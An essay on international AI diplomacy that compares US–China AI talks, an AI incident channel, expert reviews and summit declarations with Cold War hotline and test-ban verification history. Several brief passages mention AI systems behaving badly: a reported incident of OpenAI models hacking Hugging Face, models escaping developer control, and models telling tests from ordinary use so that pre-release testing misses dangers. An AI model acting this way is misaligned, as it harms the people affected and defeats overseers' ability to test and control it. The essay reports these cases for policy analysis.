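Washington and Moscow first made serious use of their hotline on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent Lyndon Johnson a message. The two exchanged about twenty messages in six days. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, on 8 June, Johnson used the line to explain that the carrier aircraft heading towards it were going only to investigate and help. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Kosygin could check the message against what the aircraft then did, so he did not have to trust Johnson for it to work.

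The Washington–Moscow hotline was much less useful when a leader wanted to mislead. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter used it to protest and received an explanation from Leonid Brezhnev that he considered false. He said publicly that the episode had changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. Leaders also used the line to make threats. On 10 June 1967, Kosygin warned over it that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline did not limit any weapon or settle any of the disputes that had led to the crisis. Both governments still thought it worth keeping, and later replaced the cable with satellite links.

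### American and Chinese talks on AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with the White House and the State Department leading for the United States and the foreign ministry for China. They issued no joint statement and set no date for another session. In separate accounts, both governments described the talks as constructive, but the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

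On 16 November 2024, at a summit of Pacific economies in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' accounts agreed on this point, which was an advance on the Geneva talks. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, since the United States had already adopted the position as policy and nobody has suggested that China wanted a machine to make the decision. The statement did not cover AI systems that detect an incoming attack or advise a leader on how to respond, and it provided no way to verify compliance. It was probably most useful as a common starting point for officials who might later discuss those systems. They did not get far, because Biden left office two months later and no second session of the Geneva talks had taken place.

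Talks resumed under Donald Trump. The two governments agreed on a new round at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In that paper, former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Governments can hold talks for this purpose without trusting each other, but it also gives each side a reason to say as little as possible.

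On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out American export controls on chips. The Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent hoped the two sides would agree on, among other things, the risks from AI agents that escape control and from non-state groups. He gave the example of an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

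China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first dialogue on AI between China and the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry may have meant the first under the trade consultation mechanism that hosted the session, since officials had already met on AI in Geneva two years earlier. Trade negotiators have their leaders' attention and meet often (this was their eighth round), but now that AI is part of the trade talks, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt discussion of AI accidents.

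Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw the episode as an early sign that the administration's public position did not match its private diplomacy. Katagiri and Min's finding that elites found private statements more credible would suggest that Chinese officials paid more attention to Bessent's proposal than to Trump's post. They also had to consider that Trump could overrule Bessent.

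The governments published their results separately over the next two days. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, quotes the passages on AI side by side.

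| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions; wanted the UN to be the main forum |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
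| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The two governments' September texts are so similar that officials must have agreed on most of the wording. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses only "AI". The difference in vocabulary is harmless in itself, but it could become a practical problem if the two governments ever had to decide which incidents the channel was for. Berkowitz found it unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

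Neither passage on AI mentions testing, limits on models or any way for one side to check what the other reports. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy could. The agency's report, published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), otherwise described a summit without major breakthroughs.

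### The November exchange and the incident channel

Bessent went further than either September text in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models, and said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also on ChinaTechNews. A week later the arrangements for the channel were still vague. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found nothing in public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

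Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug, along with unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In the same interview, he said both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule but probably comply with the second.

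The Chinese account confirmed neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) found on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. An American official's description of an agreement is weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

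It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent was in Shenzhen, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the next round. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's later remarks, as reported by Reuters, mention a session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. They don't mention the incident channel either, so there is no good reason yet to think that it works. The September 2026 texts set no date for the channel and name nobody to run it, whereas the negotiators of 1963 named a cable route and had their line running ten weeks after they signed.

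In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in effect for talking regularly before there is anything urgent to discuss. The history of the hotline supports them up to a point, since officials who have already exchanged routine messages will know who should answer and how quickly. But an AI alert is harder to act on than Johnson's message about the aircraft. Soviet radar could follow planes, whereas a government told that a model has escaped its developer's control, or that an attack on its computers was not deliberate, may have no independent way to check. Reporting an accident also reveals a weakness, so each side will want to hear about the other's accidents more than it wants to disclose its own. Without agreed thresholds, either side can decide that nothing needs reporting.

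### What two governments can settle without the others

Two rivals can discuss subjects that a large conference avoids. The AI summits cover only civil uses, while the American and Chinese leaders have talked about nuclear weapons and, according to Bessent, military operations. They do not need a text that a hundred other governments can accept. A government may also be willing to tell one rival about a dangerous flaw that it would never announce at a large conference. Because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, an agreement between their governments could cover a large share of frontier development even if no other country signed it.

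The AI talks between the United States and China have so far avoided chip controls, the subject on which agreement would require the greatest sacrifice. Roytburg reported that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, but American negotiators kept them out of the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, and he may be right about a narrow rule on human involvement. Still, Chinese officials deciding how far to trust the United States are likely to learn more from the chip rules, which cost American companies sales, than from anything the leaders said about human control.

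The September texts also leave out companies. OpenAI or a Chinese developer would probably know about a runaway model before its government did, so an alert system depends on developers reporting quickly to their own governments. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting. At the same session, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Ways for governments to verify one another's commitments would come next, followed by a global alert system, whereas Trump and Xi started with alerts and did not include verification.

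Other countries have reason to worry about what the United States and China decide without them. An AI system that escapes control in California or Hangzhou could cause damage in Lagos, but Nigeria has no place on the channel between the two powers. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Large meetings are still useful even to the two powers because they give their leaders a reason to be in the same city. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen because both were attending a summit of Pacific economies, and they are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami, where the tariff truce is also up for decision.

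## Expert meetings that try to settle the facts

Officials who doubt a rival's word can still ask their scientists whether they could detect a lie. If experts from both countries agree on the answer, their governments have one less thing to argue about, even if neither trusts the other's motives more.

The calculation from the opening section shows when this matters. There, a government gained 1 if both sides held back and lost 4 if it held back alone, and good inspection cut the loss to 1. Let q be the chance that inspection works. The expected loss is then 4 − 3q, and holding back pays when trust is above

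(4 − 3q) / (5 − 3q).

To sign, the government needs to be about 57% sure of its rival if experts put q at 0.9, and about 77% sure if they put it at 0.2. A government that is 70% sure would therefore sign in the first case and refuse in the second, so its decision depends on the experts' estimate. One that is 40% sure would refuse either way. Officials who would rather have the weapon than the treaty have a reason to prefer experts who give a low q.

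### The Geneva experts of 1958

By 1958 fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular around the world, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both talking about a ban. Dwight Eisenhower proposed that experts first meet to study how to detect violations. Nikita Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, then agreed to the meeting. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets saw the meeting as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans intended to use it to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The American delegates were three scientists, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

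The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes a single Western team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada facing delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The Soviets spent the first two days demanding a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. After they dropped that demand, evidence led them to revise their theoretical estimates of how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight to analyse more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, which the Soviets accepted with minor changes. The Soviets also resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris for weeks, fearing espionage, but eventually agreed to flights in the host country's own planes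 with foreign observers on board. Scoville read these concessions as signs that Moscow wanted an agreement, so persuasion may not have been the only reason for them.

Underground explosions were hard to identify because they send out seismic waves much like those of an earthquake. The only method the experts accepted for telling the two apart was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. Western experts wanted five stations to record a clear first movement. Meeting that standard for most explosions of one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) would have required about 650 stations worldwide, and the Soviets had proposed 100 to 110.

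William Penney, who led the British, suggested aiming at five kilotons instead, with 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. The conference recommended a system based on his plan. The experts expected it to identify 90% of seismic events of five kilotons or more, leaving between 20 and 100 unexplained events a year that would need on-site inspection. They did not agree on who would order those inspections. The West wanted every unexplained event to trigger one, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller later complained that the experts had ignored deliberate evasion. According to Scoville, they did consider some ways to cheat, such as shielding a bomb to suppress its radio signal and falsifying seismic records.

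### How new data reopened the dispute

The experts had records from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more, in a series called Hardtack II. The signals were weaker than expected, so many more small earthquakes could be mistaken for a five-kiloton bomb. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the monitoring network proposed at Geneva would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress to expect 700 to 3,000 ambiguous earthquakes a year.

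Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, then calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might give a signal 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to cheat. They refused to consider the Hardtack data, saying the seismographs differed from those specified at Geneva. The two sides also disagreed about who would staff the posts. According to *Deadlock at Geneva*, a press report from February 1959, the Soviets said they would have no confidence in international crews even in countries without nuclear weapons, such as India and Sweden. A second group of experts met late that year but could not write a joint statement, so they attached separate Soviet, British and American views to their report.

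The American estimates turned out to be badly wrong. Romney had said that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, it was clear that the true number was about zero. Part of the error lay in the conversion from seismic magnitude, m, to explosive yield, Y, in kilotons. Romney apparently used

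m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

which turns a magnitude of 4.75 into about 19 kilotons. Later measurements put the yield for that magnitude at about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at what became the main Soviet test site. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviets accepted the threshold. Neither side knew that it would have restricted Soviet tests far more tightly than American ones.

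By the winter of 1962–63, Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Seismologists could estimate how many suspicious events there would be, but they could not say how much risk of cheating, or of spying by inspectors, a government ought to accept. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would ratify a complete ban even if he and Khrushchev agreed on a number. In July 1963 the negotiators settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors because each country could monitor these tests from outside with its own instruments.

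Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the end of the 1960s, seismic monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, but too late for the treaty it was meant to support. It improved largely because the dispute had brought seismology a great deal of money. Before 1960, American support for basic research in the field was about $0.7 million a year. A government panel recommended about $18 million, and Congress provided funds on that scale.

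### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were observing it, but the US Senate did not approve it for 16 years. The treaty provided for an exchange of data on past explosions, but only after ratification. Those data would have let seismologists calibrate their estimates of the size of tests, and critics cited the uncertainty of the estimates as a reason not to ratify.

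From 1981 to 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the charge to an error in how American analysts converted seismic readings into explosive yields. They had based their formula on tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves, and corrected for only about half the difference when they applied it to Soviet tests, so they overestimated the yields. Officials also misdescribed the margin of error. Seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A defence official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. If the errors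 were independent, the chance of two such tests both measuring 150 or below was less than 1 in 1,600.

Ronald Reagan wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, the shock wave crushes it, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. This meant American technicians would have to work at the Soviet test site. Moscow had feared spying but dropped its political objections, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported in December 1987. The governments then agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would measure an explosion at the other's site.

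Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Nevada results were awkward for Washington. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX, the American on-site method, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. Readings from distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The CORRTEX result was still within the method's stated 30% margin of error.

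Ifft, one of the treaty's original negotiators, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that both sides were satisfied with the experiment and more confident that they could verify the limit. The new verification rules allowed CORRTEX measurements of tests above 50 kilotons, inspectors at tests above 35 kilotons, and seismic stations inside each country. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it came into force that December.

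The experiment removed the stated obstacle, but van der Vink and Paine argue that the real one was the Reagan and Bush administrations' wish to go on testing. CORRTEX cannot catch secret tests, because someone has to drill a hole beside the bomb in advance, and work on it took time away from pursuing a complete ban. Paine worked for an organisation that wanted such a ban, but Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, described much the same strategy in 1988 and approved of it. Congress's technology office had found that year that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX. If this account is right, the facts had been good enough for some time, and ratification had to wait until it no longer threatened anything the administration cared about.

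The scientists valued the contact. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another participant, recalled that both sides developed "a level of trust in each other." These are recollections, and they concern scientists rather than governments, but they suggest that working together on a measurement can create goodwill between people who had spent their careers designing weapons against each other.

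### Pugwash and the case against missile defence

Unlike the experts of 1958 and 1988, whom governments chose, the Pugwash scientists met unofficially and had to persuade their governments afterwards. At a conference in London in 1962, three Americans and three Soviets suggested monitoring nuclear tests with sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes". Within months Soviet diplomats proposed them as a substitute for inspectors, but the Americans were willing to discuss them only as an addition. British Pugwash (2025) credits the meeting with influencing the 1963 test ban treaty. The idea did reach the negotiators, but the treaty does not provide for black boxes.

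Pugwash's larger claim concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each superpower to two missile defence sites. American scientists and strategists had concluded that defences would make both countries less safe. Each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. In a crisis, each would be tempted to strike first, because defences could cope better with the few enemy missiles left after a first strike than with a full salvo.

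Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the treaty to an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. In his account, the community was American. Its members developed the theory at home, the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through Pugwash.

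There is good evidence that Americans changed the minds of some Soviet scientists. At Udaipur in India in early 1964, the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet delegation, spoke in favour of missile defence. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, finds that he became more sympathetic to the American view later that year, after smaller informal meetings. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, records that Americans proposed a treaty limiting missile defences in talks in 1964. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, a group of Soviet scientists wrote in the 1980s that American physicists had helped to convince the group's senior colleagues in the late 1960s.

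It is much less certain whether those scientists then changed Soviet policy. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits Pugwash and a related study group with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position." A 1972 Soviet memorandum, quoted in a presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, lists the ABM Treaty among six agreements that grew out of Pugwash proposals. But the memorandum comes from the papers of Millionshchikov, who had good reason to view his own work favourably.

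Rani relies heavily on Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the main study of the Soviet side, and tests the argument step by step. Soviet Pugwash scientists had connections to Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues, but there is very little direct evidence of what the scientists told them. Soviet leaders also heard the case against missile defence from American officials. They may also have decided that the technology did not work, in which case they lost almost nothing by giving it up. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that they still had hopes for it and needed persuading, which makes the chance that Pugwash was decisive roughly even at best. She nevertheless calls it a big win for track-two dialogue. A reader of her analysis objected that her evidence is too weak to support that description, which seems fair.

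Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think that Pugwash arguably affected the climate of opinion and may have affected policy directly, but many of the relevant records are still classified, so historians may never settle the matter. Pugwash is also the most celebrated case of track-two dialogue, so even a firm finding that it worked would be weak evidence of what an ordinary dialogue achieves.

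### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley in 2023, governments commissioned a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 wrote the second edition, with full discretion over the content. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed a consolidated draft, as did senior scientists, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

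China nominated an expert to the 2026 panel. The United States did not, although an official from its Commerce Department had sat on the panel for the first edition. American researchers and companies still took part, so the review probably lost little expertise. But Washington's absence left the government with the most influence over frontier developers free to ignore the findings. China's participation does not commit it to the findings either, because panel members gave only technical feedback and no government has to endorse the text. The AI review does not oblige any government to do what the Soviet delegates did in 1958, when they accepted specific conclusions that went against their own figures.

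Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and it is hard to name a law or company decision that would have been different without their review. They note that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but those companies had other reasons to do so. If the review has had influence, it has most likely been through the people who worked on it. Bengio, for instance, also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which would make the review's effect difficult to separate from his own.

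Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. An annual report on a quantity that triples each year is wrong by a factor of three by the time the next one appears, and progress in 2026 was faster than that. In October 2025, the team began issuing shorter updates between editions. In the test-ban dispute, waiting helped the experts because the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same while seismologists learned more about it. Officials who wait for better evidence about AI get evidence about models that companies have already replaced. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long the "evidence dilemma".

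AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so testing before release may miss a dangerous ability. A developer could therefore pass on a misleading result in good faith, whereas a government that wanted to hide an underground nuclear test from seismographs in 1959 would have had to dig an enormous cavity.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Governments need common testing methods if they are to believe each other's results. Leaders meeting in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network. In the network's first joint exercise that November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of one of Meta's Llama models, partly to learn how differences in method affect the results. An exercise in July 2025 covered how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks. Agreeing on methods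 in advance makes it harder to reject results on technical grounds, as the Soviets did when they rejected the Hardtack data because the Americans had used the wrong seismographs.

The institutes' purposes have meanwhile diverged. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose brief included resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and in October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network dropped the word "safety" in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain. A narrower focus on measurement may have helped to keep the Americans involved, but it also makes the network less likely to warn that a model is too dangerous to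 release.

China was not among the network's founders. Around the time of the Paris summit, several Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. So the network mostly helps allies, who had the least reason to doubt each other, compare results. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed in November 2026 would do more to build trust between rivals, if it takes place.

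### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, are the closest equivalent to Pugwash in AI. They began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Western participants have included Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Chinese participants have included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. All four contributed to the International AI Safety Report, Yao and Zhang as senior advisers.

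In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI development, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification. A statement from Shanghai in July 2025 warned that advanced systems might escape human control, and asked developers to show that their models were safe before deploying them.

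These statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on what to fear, which is useful to know when politicians claim that the other side does not care about safety. They don't show that either government shares the scientists' view. When Xi spoke in Washington of keeping AI under human control, he was using an idea the scientists had promoted, but many other people had promoted it too, and China had its own reasons for adopting it.

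Some of the Chinese participants are well placed to pass ideas on to their government. Fu Ying, who attended in Beijing, is a former deputy foreign minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua has led an official expert committee on AI governance. The best-known Western participants are academics with less influence in Washington, where the administration declined to back Bengio's 2026 review. They also lack first-hand knowledge like that of the physicists of 1988, who worked in the laboratories that built the bombs and knew the designs. Employees of a few companies hold much of the comparable knowledge about frontier AI, and they cannot share it with foreign colleagues unless their employer, and often their government, allows it.

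## Joint declarations: what they say and who signs

A joint declaration carries governments' names, whereas scientists from rival countries can agree on a danger without committing either government to anything. Officials usually spend weeks resolving each other's objections before a declaration appears, so its wording is a fair guide to the most that every signer would accept in public. Comparing the texts of successive summits shows how that limit changed.

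### How officials write a conference text

The host drafts the declaration and sends it to the invited governments. Their officials ask for changes, and the host removes whatever an important participant refuses to accept. Little is usually left to decide by the time leaders arrive. A government that still objects can decline to sign, or sign and record a reservation.

Preparation for the Paris summit of February 2025 began with a working group on AI governance. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describe how 29 states met for seven months with companies, international organisations and civil society groups to map the field. The 27 members of the European Union also had to approve the summit text before the European Commission could endorse it for the Union. According to the Council of the European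 Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), the written vote opened on 5 February, was extended twice, and closed at 19:09 the next day with every government in favour. Italy added that it did not yet have enough detail to decide whether to join a platform for public-interest AI, one of the projects the text announced.

The wording changed again after that vote. In the draft of 7 February, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants said they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." The final version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), omits that sentence, and participants only take note of discussions in other forums. The mapping, which 29 states had worked on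 for seven months, was instead included in a statement by the two co-chairs that committed nobody else.

The final version also has a new footnote that ties the phrase "multistakeholder dialogues" to the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process of 2003–05 that treated public policy on the internet as the sovereign right of states. It is unclear who asked for either change. A government that dislikes giving companies and campaigners an equal voice would have had reason to want the footnote.

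India settled the wording of its declaration earlier. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft that was circulating on 10 February, nine days before participants adopted the text in New Delhi. The draft is almost identical to the adopted text but still had "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders for the endorsing countries.

Lists of signatories can keep growing for weeks, which is why published totals disagree. For New Delhi, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and organisations on 21 February, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, which matches the numbering on the French list, although that list includes Estonia twice. A later article, Climate Action's *Leaders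 from government business and international organisations*, gives 61. "Signing" is also a loose word for joining a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of the countries "represented", and New Zealand joined almost a year after the meeting.

### Four summits, five texts

The four summits produced five texts to compare, because at Seoul the leaders issued one and the ministers issued a longer one. The signer counts below come from the official lists.

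| Text | Dangers mentioned | What signers undertake | Date or check | Signers | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Identify shared risks, develop national policies, support research | Meet again in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Build a network for AI safety research | None | 10 countries and the EU | China, India |
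| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Identify the point at which risks become severe | Proposals before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil |
| Paris, February 2025 | Digital divides, market concentration, threats to reliable information | Widen access to AI, continue work on transparency | None for safety | 57 countries, the EU and other bodies | United States, United Kingdom |
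| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unspecified "security aspects" | Take note of voluntary schemes | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa |

The Bletchley Declaration's signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but they qualified their commitments so heavily that a government could do nothing without breaking its word. They resolved to identify and understand the risks "and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" soften their commitments five times in about three pages. The signatories also agreed that national approaches might differ.

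The ministers in Seoul went furthest. The text that the Australian government published describes specific abilities that would make a model dangerous, including deception and copying itself without human approval. The ministers planned to work out thresholds, the levels at which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit. The promise is soft, but it has a subject and a deadline, so anyone can check whether governments kept it.

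The Paris statement commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies made there, but it did not mention thresholds. Some work on thresholds had taken place elsewhere, including a public consultation that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held in the summer of 2024. But no summit text reports a result or explains why there wasn't one.

Discussion of safety had almost disappeared by the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026). The summit's declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety", "risk", "governance" or "human rights". Governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of potential risks, whereas in New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects remains important."

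### China at Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to Bletchley over objections in his own party, including from his predecessor Liz Truss, who asked him to withdraw the invitation. Sunak argued that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and signed the declaration.

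China was not part of the narrower session the next day, which dealt with testing models for dangers to national security. The British chair's summary, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten company participants, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Britain had in effect arranged two conferences, one with China that produced a general statement and another with allies that discussed who would test what. This let Sunak include a rival without asking his partners to share sensitive methods with it.

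The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. One of their aims was to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that does not appear in the Bletchley text. China did not sign the leaders' declaration and would probably not have accepted that phrase.

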